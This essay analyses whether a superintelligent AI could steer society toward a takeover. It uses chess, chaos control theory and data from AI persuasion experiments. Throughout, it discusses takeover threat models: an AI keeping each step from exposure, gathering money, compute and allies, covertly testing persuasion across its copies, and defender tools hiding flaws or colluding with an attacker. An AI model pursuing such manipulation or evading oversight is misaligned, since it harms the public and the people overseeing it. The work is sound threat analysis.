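Yudkowsky has long used chess to argue that we can predict what a superior intelligence will achieve without being able to predict its actions. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines watching former world chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to guess Kasparov's moves any better than the opponent's, but he can predict that Kasparov will probably win. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the same idea to superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim to know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but not how.

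This is a sound reply to the claim that a takeover is impossible because nobody can describe the steps. The stronger player doesn't foresee the whole game either. Kasparov looked some moves ahead, judged which positions were promising, and thought again after each of his opponent's moves.

Chess players can even calculate how likely the stronger side is to win. Under the usual rating system, a player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

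expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 400 points gives an expected share of 91 per cent. The formula needs no information about the moves, but it does need the ratings, which come from earlier games. We expect Kasparov to win because he has beaten so many strong players. No AI has a comparable record of taking over societies, so the size of its lead in that contest, or whether it has one, is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

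Small improvements can decide a chess game. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a test of the chess program Stockfish on 100 mid-game positions. Once the program was examining about half a million positions before each move, doubling that number changed its choice only about 5 per cent of the time. The paper cites this as evidence that huge increases in computing power bring modest gains in planning. But it estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

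Luck doesn't necessarily protect the weaker side either. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professional poker players in a 120,000-hand match, although it couldn't predict the next card any better than they could. Over enough rounds, a small edge makes overall victory almost certain. Someone with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001.

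The analogy holds best when a contest consists of many separate choices, one side is clearly better at them, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Some parts of social life meet these conditions. A company that sets millions of prices a day, or a campaign that tests thousands of advertisements, can benefit from a slight edge without forecasting far ahead.

A bid for political power is less like poker, because it has few rounds and one bad loss may end it. If each of 100 steps carries a 1 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure ends the plan, the AI has only a 37 per cent chance of completing them all. It might make each step safer, but it can't rely on average performance as a poker player can.

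Chess also starts with equal forces and fixed rules. A grandmaster who begins without a queen may well lose to a good amateur, and an AI that can only send messages starts with much less than a government has. People who are losing to the AI can change the law, call in allies or switch it off, while a losing chess player can only make another legal move. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently intelligent AI would plan for these responses, as Kasparov plans for his opponent's best reply. That may be true if the AI's lead is large enough, but showing that it is would take evidence about AI and society rather than chess.

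AI Impacts compares how much extra intelligence helps in three games. Almost everyone learns to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so extra intelligence is useless there. At chess, computers have been ahead of the best humans since 1997. In pinball, there is a limit to what any player can predict, though a machine could still win through faster reactions. Gaining power in a society probably has elements of all three games.

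### AI agents can complete longer tasks

The most obvious recent challenge to Barak and Edelman is that AI systems can do increasingly long tasks on their own. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures this by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then working out the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). That length was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. It doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and has kept rising since.

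METR calls this length a "time horizon". It is the time a person would need for the work, though the AI may finish much sooner. Unlike a forecast horizon, it doesn't measure how far ahead anyone has to predict. A programmer can spend five hours fixing a fault without predicting anything beyond the next test of the code. Someone can guess in a second who will govern France in fifteen years, but a good answer would need a fifteen-year forecast.

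Most of METR's tasks are short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because a program or a person can check the finished work. An AI doing them can also run its code, see an error and try again, and the code doesn't change its behaviour to frustrate the AI. Barak and Edelman predicted progress on such tasks. Barak expected an AI working alone for long periods to proceed in small steps that people could understand, much as a self-driving car would cross America by driving from one point to the next.

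AI's success at longer tasks does weaken their argument about training. They thought rewards would become too rare to learn from as the number of steps grew, yet developers have found ways to train systems that work through hundreds of steps. This may be because most long tasks provide signs of progress along the way. Running a country provides some too, such as opinion polls and budget figures, but many of its results take years to appear. An AI that can work reliably for months could also carry out a long adaptive strategy, even if it forecasts no further ahead than people do.

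### Who is hurt more by unpredictability?

If nobody can predict society far ahead, the people guarding against a hostile AI can't either. They can't tell which of today's harmless-looking contracts or appointments will matter in ten years, and they may not recognise a dangerous series of them until it is well advanced. A manipulator might even benefit from confusion if it reacts faster than they do. But defenders don't always need to know what an attacker is planning. For example, a rule that two people must approve every large payment works even against frauds that nobody has thought of yet.

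An AI would also know its own limits, so if it had no advantage in ten-year plans, it would have little reason to choose one. It could instead look for a plan that takes weeks and relies on skills where its lead is large, such as breaking into computer systems. Or it could collect money, computing power and allies without deciding in advance how to use them, since these are useful in almost any future. So even if Barak and Edelman's argument is entirely right about long plans, it gives little reason to feel safe from short ones.

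They expect people to use short-term AI against such threats. AI tools that help attackers find weaknesses in software can also help defenders fix those weaknesses, or write programs that are mathematically proven to resist certain attacks. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* similarly concludes that people could build AI tools without goals of their own to "match wits" with AI systems that have them. Barak, who has since joined OpenAI, argued in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want.

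Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and computers used to beat computers playing chess alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a self-taught program from 2017, and they presume this is because the human would no longer add anything. They think the real world is different because its unpredictability makes the computer's deep calculations less useful. People also have an advantage that doesn't depend on calculation, since voters and boards choose leaders partly on trust, and many would distrust an AI.

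The defence also depends on whether people can trust their own AI tools. It is hard to define a goal such as "prevent hacking" precisely enough for a machine to pursue it as intended, and a tool that has learned to satisfy its inspectors may hide problems from them. Many defenders are also likely to use the same few models. If those models shared a hidden flaw or tended to cooperate with the attacker, people would have far less help than Barak and Edelman assume, even if no one could predict far ahead.

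## Can a system be steered by someone who cannot predict it?

The main reply to the objection from unpredictability is that a manipulator could steer a society by watching and correcting it instead of forecasting what it will do. Many people can balance a broom upright on one hand this way, although none of them could say which way it would fall if they stopped moving. Control theory can be used to calculate when this approach works.

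### Back to the pinball table

Heninger claims a player who can't predict a chaotic game can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well. The writer Gwern Branwen replies that a limit on prediction doesn't imply a limit on skill. The dozen-bounce calculation is for a ball that nobody touches, but skill at pinball consists of touching the ball at the right moment. Branwen also asks whether Heninger's conclusion would have been different if the calculation had given 120 bounces. If not, the number has little to do with how well anyone can play. He says the best players keep a ball going for days by keeping it in the predictable parts of the table, and stop mainly because they are tired.

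Heninger had already conceded that experts play this way. In a footnote he calls the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. On the AI Impacts wiki, he and Johnson write that chaos makes games like pinball "more about reacting to new information than about planning your future moves". They also accept that people can sometimes engineer the chaos out of a system, or choose which pattern of chaotic motion it follows.

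Heninger and Branwen agree about how experts play but draw different lessons from it. Heninger sees a limit because players who had to use the bumpers could do little better than chance, while Branwen sees a success because experts get high scores, which is the aim of the game. Branwen's measure seems the right one for a manipulator that can choose its route to power. Heninger's limit would still matter if every route led through parts of society as unpredictable as the bumpers.

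Branwen also points out that someone who badly needed a high score could cheat. They could drag the ball with a magnet, open the cabinet and change the settings, or fake a photograph of the scoreboard. Chaos theory doesn't rule out any of these methods, though a good lock and an attentive owner might prevent them.

### Holding a chaotic system still

A short equation shows how someone can control a system they can't predict. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Biologists use equations like this as crude models of an animal population that grows when it is small and crashes when it is overcrowded. From almost any starting value, x jumps about chaotically.

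One exception is x = 3/4. Since 4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/4, a population that starts exactly there stays there, like a perfectly upright broom. If it starts slightly off, at 3/4 + e, the next value is

4(3/4 + e)(1/4 − e) = 3/4 − 2e − 4e²

After one step, the deviation e becomes −2e − 4e². When e is small, the last term hardly matters, so the deviation doubles and changes sign at each step. An error of one millionth grows past 0.1 in 17 steps.

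Now suppose a controller can see x and add a small amount to the next value. If the controller adds 2e, it cancels the doubling and leaves a deviation of only −4e². The table shows what happens to a deviation of 0.01.

| Step | Deviation if left alone | Deviation with a nudge at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | −0.0204 | −0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0391 | −0.0000006 |
| 3 | −0.0844 | practically 0 |
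| 4 | 0.1403 | practically 0 |
| 5 | −0.3593 | practically 0 |

This controller forecasts only one step ahead. It couldn't predict where x would be in fifty steps if it stopped nudging, and it doesn't need to. The required nudges also shrink quickly. The first is 0.02, the second is 0.0008 in the other direction, and the third is about 0.000001.

The controller has a harder time if x starts far from 3/4 and no nudge can exceed 0.02. It must then wait until x happens to come within 0.01 of 3/4, where a nudge that small can cancel the doubling. *The control of chaos*, a review of the field by Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), estimates the average wait as 1 divided by the share of time that the system spends in the target zone. For this equation, the share of time spent near a value x is proportional to 1/(π√(x(1 − x))). That gives 1.47 per cent for the zone within 0.01 of 3/4, and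 so an estimated average wait of 68 steps.

That figure is the average gap between visits, and visits come in clusters, because an x that lands within 0.005 of the target will still be within 0.01 one step later. From a random start, the average wait for the first visit is about twice as long, roughly 135 steps. If the nudges are ten times weaker, the wait is ten times longer. A weak controller can still succeed by waiting longer, but only if it has the time and nothing else goes wrong in the meantime.

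### Control without equations

The example would mean little for societies if the controller had to know the system's equation, because nobody has an equation for a society. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that the controller doesn't need one. The paper's method uses the infinitely many *unstable periodic orbits* in a chaotic system, which are patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The equation above, for example, could in principle alternate between 0.35 and 0.90 (to two decimal places). A chaotic system keeps coming close to each of these patterns, follows it for a while and then moves away.

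The controller first records a measurable quantity for a long time. It locates the system's periodic orbits by finding moments when the system nearly repeats itself, then picks the orbit that best suits its goal. From the same records, it estimates how deviations near that orbit grow or shrink. It also measures how the orbit moves when a setting, such as a voltage, changes slightly. The controller then waits until the system passes close to the chosen orbit and changes the setting just enough to put the system on a path that leads back to the orbit by itself.

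Ott and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with two variables. They measured the average wait from 128 random starting points for each of many limits on the size of the nudges. The wait grew as the nudges got weaker, at about the rate their theory predicted. They also added random noise, which the controller could absorb as long as it never exceeded a certain size. Rare larger shocks knocked the system off its orbit, and the controller had to wait for it to return. The method fails when such shocks are frequent.

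Chaos can even help a controller. In a calm system, small nudges produce only small changes. A chaotic system has many different patterns of behavior, and a controller can switch it between them with small nudges. Ott and colleagues call this "a great advantage". Salganik and Watts exploited a similar sensitivity among music listeners by showing them false download counts.

In 1990 physicists used the method to control a vibrating metal ribbon whose stiffness depended on a magnetic field, switching it between two patterns at will. Boccaletti and colleagues list later successes with lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. They also write that controlling patterns spread out over space, as in turbulent fluids, was still an open problem. A society, with millions of people influencing one another in different places, looks more like a turbulent fluid than the ribbon.

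Laboratory success hasn't always led to practical use either. In *Quick look applications of chaos theory*, Van Nostrand and Altair checked some commonly cited applications and found that most had never come into wide use. The experiments show that control is possible without long-range prediction, but not how far it extends beyond small, well-instrumented systems.

### Using sensitivity to travel

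Instead of waiting, a controller can use the system's sensitivity to reach its target sooner. Suppose it can move x once, by up to 0.02 in either direction, which lets it choose a starting point from a range 0.04 wide. That range doubles at each step on average, so after about five steps it covers everything from 0 to 1, and at least one of the starting points will lead to a value near 3/4. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) developed a simple procedure of this kind and showed that it works even with some noise.

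To reach the target in five steps instead of 135, the controller has to forecast all five. It needs to know the present value of x to within about 0.0003 to land within 0.01 of the target, because any error will grow about 32-fold on the way. Reaching a distant target quickly therefore takes a longer forecast and better measurements than staying near one, which takes a forecast of only one step.

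NASA used this kind of sensitivity to send a spacecraft to a comet outside its original mission. The spacecraft, ISEE-3, was launched in August 1978 to study the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun. Brandt's *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley* reports that it spent four years circling L1, a point between the Earth and the Sun where an object can keep pace with the Earth. Orbits around L1 are unstable. A small deviation nearly triples about every 23 days, and controllers have to correct it before it gets too large.

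On 10 June 1982 the spacecraft's controllers began to use the instability instead of resisting it. daviddarling.info's *ICE (International Cometary Explorer)* describes a series of 15 small burns that gradually moved the spacecraft towards a second balance point, between the Earth and the Moon. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* lists 37 manoeuvres, five passes by the Moon and two close passes by the Earth before the spacecraft left for the comet. One of the passes by the Moon took it within 120 kilometres of the lunar surface.

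The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA craft to rendezvous with a comet* reports that controllers were still adjusting the spacecraft's path in May 1985, four months before it flew through the comet's tail.

daviddarling.info says the spacecraft had "very little" fuel left, while *ISEE-3 to ICE* describes a surplus. Either way, controllers relied mostly on gravity to move it. They had found the route largely by trial and error, and the mathematics of controlling chaos came eight years later. daviddarling.info adds that NASA used a more refined version of the technique for Genesis, a mission that collected solar wind particles.

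ISEE-3 shows that steering a sensitive system can take little effort, but it is a poor example of steering without prediction, because engineers know the laws of gravity almost exactly and could forecast the spacecraft's path for weeks at a time. A manipulator's short-range forecasts of people would be far worse.

*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022), by Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun, also tested small, repeated nudges, using a highly simplified three-variable model of moving air. The model's state circles one of two loops and switches between them at irregular intervals. The controller had only imperfect measurements, but it kept making short forecasts and nudged the system whenever a switch seemed likely. This kept the system on the chosen loop, with nudges less than 3 per cent as large as the measurement errors. Control worked better when the forecasts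 extended further ahead, so prediction was still useful to a controller that could correct itself.

A year later, Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used the same approach to make extreme events rarer in a model with 40 variables. In both studies the controller could change the simulated weather directly and precisely, which nobody can do to the real atmosphere. AI Impacts considers real weather partly controllable because people can seed clouds, but notes that a controller would have to adjust its inputs daily.

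### How much information steering takes

Chaos theory limits how far anyone can forecast, and control theory has a comparable limit on steering. It is called the *data-rate theorem*, and two pairs of engineers, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published general versions of it in 2004. It applies to linear systems, in which each deviation grows or shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. These factors are the system's *eigenvalues*, written λ. A direction is unstable if its factor is larger than 1 in size. To keep the system stable, the controller must receive feedback at a rate of

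R > sum of log₂|λ| over all the unstable directions (in bits per step)

Near 3/4, the equation in the worked example has one direction and a factor of −2, so the controller needs more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in a certain interval. One step later, that interval is twice as wide. Learning which half contains x takes one bit and brings the interval back to its old width. With less than one bit per step, the uncertainty keeps growing until the controller no longer knows which way to push, however intelligent or powerful it is.

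Boccaletti and colleagues describe chaotic systems as sources of information, because the behavior of such systems gradually reveals details of the starting state that were too small to measure. Our equation produces one new bit per step on average, and a controller has to take in information at least as fast as the system produces it.

The theorem sets a real limit on any intelligence, but the limit is often easy to meet. Keeping the ISEE-3 spacecraft near L1 needed only about 1.4 bits of feedback every 23 days for its one unstable direction. Yudkowsky's argument is about a channel through which an AI can influence the world, while the theorem is about the information that comes back. A one-page email contains thousands of bits, so a text channel could in principle carry enough feedback to stabilise many directions at once. But most of those bits would be useless unless they described the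 growing deviations and arrived in time to correct them.

### Four things a controller needs

The theorem assumes that the controller can push with unlimited strength and knows exactly what each push will do. A real controller must observe the system, act quickly, push hard enough, and have some knowledge of how the system responds locally. The worked example shows how much of each is enough.

The controller can work with rough measurements. If it misreads x by 0.001 at each step, it will still hold x within about 0.002 of the target for as long as it keeps making corrections. A forecast that starts with the same error would be off by more than 0.1 after seven steps.

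A controller can steer some systems without observing them at all. A pendulum will stand upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, because the shaking makes upright a stable position. The motor doesn't have to sense which way the pendulum is leaning. The social equivalent would be changing the rules so that people end up where the controller wants them without further attention, which normally takes more power than an adviser has.

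*Feedback delay*, the time between an action and usable evidence of its effect, matters because errors grow between corrections. Suppose random events disturb x by up to 0.001 at every step. A controller that corrects at every step keeps x from straying much further than that. If it measures x only every fifth step, an existing error grows 32-fold between measurements, and the five new disturbances can add up to 0.001 × (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1), or 0.031. Correcting that would take a nudge of about 0.06, three times the controller's limit.

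A good local model can make up for some delay. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) covers systems that move too fast for the original method. The controller calculates each correction one or more cycles ahead, which leaves more time to measure and act, but it cannot allow for shocks that arrive in the meantime.

*Control authority* is the largest change the controller can make at each step. If nudges are limited to 0.02, the controller can't hold x once the deviation is much above 0.02, because the doubling then adds more than the strongest nudge can remove. For example, a deviation of 0.03 grows to 0.044 in size even with the strongest nudge. The controller's best option is then to stop nudging and wait for x to return close to the target value.

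The controller's knowledge of how the system responds can be crude. Deviations double at each step, but a controller that believed they grew by a factor of 1.5 would still succeed. It would remove three-quarters of the doubled deviation, halving the original deviation at each step. Any estimate between 1 and 3 works. But a controller that estimated the factor correctly and pushed x away from the target would make the deviation quadruple instead of double. Similarly, a campaigner whose advertisement annoys the voters it was meant to win over can do more harm by trying harder.

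To some extent, a controller can trade these requirements against one another. Branwen's example is the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor, which would escape within milliseconds without control. The systems that hold it in place react extremely fast but are not especially intelligent. A slower controller would need better forecasts or stronger magnets.

AI Impacts states similar conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller has to supply a signal of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and do it faster than the Lyapunov time. Heninger and Johnson apply these conditions to the human brain. If the brain amplifies random events at the scale of atoms, an outsider could correct for them only by acting on individual atoms inside someone's head. If those events average out at some larger scale, such as the firing of neurons, the important disturbances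 would come from the person's surroundings, which an outsider might control.

They conclude that nobody could completely control a brain, because this would take precise microscopic inputs more than once a second. That seems right, but few manipulators want complete control. A fraudster who wants a signature doesn't need to control anything else the victim does. The mathematics doesn't show whether messages to people and institutions can meet the four conditions for narrower aims like this. That depends on facts about society.

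### When short forecasts can replace long ones

A controller that can nudge x freely at every step can soon correct an old mistake, but people often have to live with theirs because they would lose too much by changing course. In Millner and Heyen's model, a decision-maker keeps adjusting to a changing environment and loses something both by being badly adjusted and by adjusting. Millner and Heyen asked whether such a person would gain more from better short-run forecasts or better long-run ones.

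A textbook version of the problem shows what adjustment costs do. Suppose that each year the decision-maker pays the square of the gap between their activity and what conditions call for, plus α times the square of the change they make that year. A large α means that change is expensive. If they care equally about every future year, the best rule is to take a weighted average of present and forecast conditions, and to move a fixed part of the way towards it. Each additional year ahead gets a weight μ times that of the year before, where

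μ = (1 + 2α − √(1 + 4α)) / 2α

| Cost of change (α) | Part of the way moved each year | Weight on conditions five or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 21% |
| 100 | 10% | 61% |

Distant forecasts hardly matter when it is easy to change course, but they count for more than near-term ones when it is hard. Long-run predictability may therefore matter most to anyone who has difficulty changing course.

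Millner and Heyen found that short-run predictability can be much more important than long-run predictability, even when adjustment is expensive, the distant future matters a lot and long-run uncertainty is large. The table suggests part of the reason. Someone facing high costs moves only a tenth of the way each year, so a mistaken long-range forecast does limited damage before a better one replaces it. If changes in the environment tend to last, a good forecast for next year also improves the forecast for every year after that.

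This supports the main reply because it shows that decision-makers with long-term goals can often manage with short forecasts. But the result is weaker for decisions that are hard to revise, such as the farmer's choice of crop at the start of the season. A manipulator would probably face both kinds of decision. It could win an official's confidence gradually and stop if the official grew suspicious, but it couldn't take back a threat or make people forget that they had caught it lying.

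### Holding a state and reaching a new one

Most of these results are about keeping a system near a state that it would visit anyway. Ott and colleagues say explicitly that their method uses orbits the system already has and doesn't create new ones with very different properties. In the worked example, holding x at 3/4 takes almost no effort once it is there. To hold x at 0.6 instead, the controller would have to push it down by 0.36 at every step, because 0.6 turns into 0.96 when left alone. With nudges limited to 0.02, the controller could never do this, however well it observed the system and however fast it reacted.

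A society in which an AI holds overwhelming power may be like 0.6. No society has been in that state, so a manipulator couldn't wait for events to bring society close to it and then make a small correction. The manipulator would have to change how society works, step by step, until the new state could last. Each step would change how society responds, which the manipulator had learned from earlier steps.

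The AI would also need to know whether it was getting closer to its goal. The controller in the example can always measure its distance from 3/4. But in a maze, the path that leads straight towards the exit may be a dead end, so a walker who heads for the exit at every turn can get stuck. Someone seeking power over many years may likewise be unable to tell whether a new alliance has brought the goal nearer. Feedback about the last step isn't enough to show this without some idea of the route ahead, and that requires forecasting.

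The systems in this section, such as the spacecraft, also don't resist being steered. Suppose instead that an opponent can nudge x too, by up to 0.01 at every step, and that neither side sees the other's move in advance. The controller can cancel the existing deviation but not the opponent's latest nudge, which will have doubled by the time the controller can respond. To hold x near 3/4, the controller therefore needs to be able to nudge x by at least about 0.02 at each step, twice the opponent's limit. If deviations tripled at each step, it would need three times the opponent's limit.

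In an unstable system, a state is easier to disturb than to maintain. This favours people who want to stop a manipulator from keeping a society in a state it wouldn't stay in by itself, as long as they notice the manipulation and are free to act. It helps them much less if the manipulator aims for something that maintains itself, such as a long contract, a change in the law or a computer system that everyone has come to depend on, because opponents would then have to make the sustained effort.

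## What would steering society through messages require?

Anyone who steers an unpredictable system has to observe it, act before errors grow too large, influence it strongly enough, and know roughly how it responds. An AI that can only write to people or advise them would have to exert that influence through its messages. Experiments on AI persuasion and research on online platforms give some idea of how much influence those messages could have.

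### Telling whether a message worked

Suppose half of a country supports a policy, and an AI wants to know whether a new argument would raise support. It can give the argument to one randomly chosen group, have a neutral conversation with another, and compare the two afterwards. Any two groups will differ a little by luck, so a small effect shows up reliably only in large groups. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people each group must then contain is

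n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the level of support without the argument and p₂ is the level with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

| Rise in support from 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). A service with 200 million users could detect a one-point shift by experimenting on about one user in 2,500. It could even detect a shift of a tenth of a point, which no political campaign could do.

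The company that runs the service could run such a test more easily than the AI itself, because the company keeps records of all conversations, while a chatbot normally handles one at a time. To run one secretly, the AI would need access to those records or a way for its many copies to share results, and either would give people a chance to catch it.

An AI that advises only one leader has no comparison group. If a president signs a bill after hearing the AI's advice, the AI can't tell whether she would have signed anyway. Even an AI that advised 400 officials and gave half of them a different argument could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more between the two halves.

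The adviser learns things that a survey would miss, because the president can say what still worries her. But people are poor judges of what persuades them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that how persuasive a message seems is rarely related to how much it changes opinions.

A manipulator can also measure the wrong outcome accurately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Filling the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of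 eight methods for getting signatures. An AI that wanted people to act but measured only their opinions could have chosen that method.

### Platforms that change what they predict

Computer scientists have a measure of how much a company can change its users' behavior. It comes from research on *performative prediction*, which studies forecasts that change what they predict, like the radio station's forecast of a jam on the bridge.

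Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, consider everything a firm could do at a given moment, such as changing which videos it recommends. For each action, they compare what every user would do with what the same user does now, and take the average difference. The firm's *performative power* is the largest of these averages:

P = max over actions f of [ average over users u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u) ]

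Here z(u) describes user u's present behaviour, and z_f(u) describes that user's behaviour if the firm takes action f.

A video site can increase its profits by learning what people like, or by steering them towards tastes that are easier to predict and sell to. Hardt and colleagues prove that when a firm's only aim is accurate prediction, steering can improve on learning by at most an amount proportional to the firm's performative power, P. Such a firm therefore gains little from steering over learning if its performative power is low.

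Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power for search engines. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged search results at random, and the experiment covered about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 per cent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half.

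That is a lot of influence for such a small change, but people have little reason to care which of two similar pages they open. P also includes any change in behaviour, whether or not it helps the firm reach a goal, and it covers only one action at one time. A high score doesn't mean that a search engine could steer its users toward a chosen outcome over ten years.

Hardt and colleagues also use a simple model of where such power comes from, in which people change their behaviour to get something from a firm, as video makers change their videos to get a site to recommend them. People will make no more effort than the service is worth to them over the alternatives. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero.

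An AI adviser with equally good rivals would therefore have little of this power. But the people in the model know which firm treats them better, while someone whose adviser is manipulating them may see no reason to switch.

### How far can an AI move people in conversation?

Control authority, the size of the change a manipulator can make at each step, is easier to measure for persuasion than for most other kinds of influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o raised agreement with the position it argued for by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

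The same experiments tested whether feedback makes an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 past conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models and about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial ones. Both gains were small compared with the effect the models already had.

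In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations with the public also took part.

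| Persuader | Points added to agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An official who reads only the first paragraph of a briefing might therefore be about as safe from an AI as from a good human advocate.

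The AI could also get people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat. The fundraisers, whose firm used to raise money for the same charity, increased donations by about 7 pence. In the petition experiments, the AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one study and 20 in the other. The gains were largest among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly got sympathisers to act rather than recruiting opponents.

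These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone from the 2026 contest again in September, and 2,782 people answered the opinion questions, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the AI had no statistically detectable effect on how much of a new £1 bonus people gave.

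A manipulator that relied on changing opinions would have to keep talking to people to keep its gains. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If each monthly conversation added 13 points and 40 per cent of the total effect survived to the next, it would eventually vary between about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that researchers and pundits have generally accepted this assumption about partisan media, but Hackenburg and colleagues list it as an open question for AI.

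### From paid surveys to real campaigns

Real political campaigns achieve much less. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as home visits, phone calls and letters, in American elections. They estimated that its average effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds months before an election, but the change had faded by polling day. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 survey experiments on political adverts during the 2016 campaign and found that the adverts had small effects, whatever the message or audience.

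Unlike these campaigns, the chatbot experiments paid people to take part, included nobody arguing the other side, and mostly covered issues on which people had no candidate or party to defend. Kalla and other researchers also compared chatbots directly with campaign material. On whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition, a chatbot and a video each raised support by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. So the gap between experiments and campaigns may be due more to the setting than to any special power of AI.

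Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would carry over to YouTube. The median estimate was 14 per cent, but individual estimates ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.

The first difficulty is getting people to talk to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that winning a vote this way would cost $48 to $74, depending on how they recruited people, compared with $100 for video adverts.

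That comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes that a chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the survey, while an advert would keep only 1 per cent of its effect. If both kept 14 per cent of their effect, the experts' median estimate, a vote would cost about $7 through adverts and $340 to $530 through the chatbot.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how many people a message reaches. If a conversation moves people by 13 points but reaches only 1 per cent of voters, average opinion moves by 0.13 points. A message that reaches every voter and moves them by half a point shifts the average almost four times as much.

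A popular chatbot already has an audience and could influence the same people for years. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a single campaign advert is a tiny share of the political messages a person meets in a lifetime. The effect of one advert can therefore be small even if the combined effect of all those messages is large. Field studies of campaigns give good reason to doubt that an AI could swing an election with a few weeks of messages, but they are much weaker evidence about an assistant that people consult every day for ten years.

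### Does a manipulator need to simulate its target?

AI Impacts argues that a manipulator couldn't rely on testing remarks on a copy of someone's brain, because chaos would soon make the copy diverge from the original. The copy might then predict the person less well than ordinary rules of thumb. For the same reason, AI Impacts thinks an AI is less likely to be able to design an image or sentence that triggers a precise reaction in a particular person.

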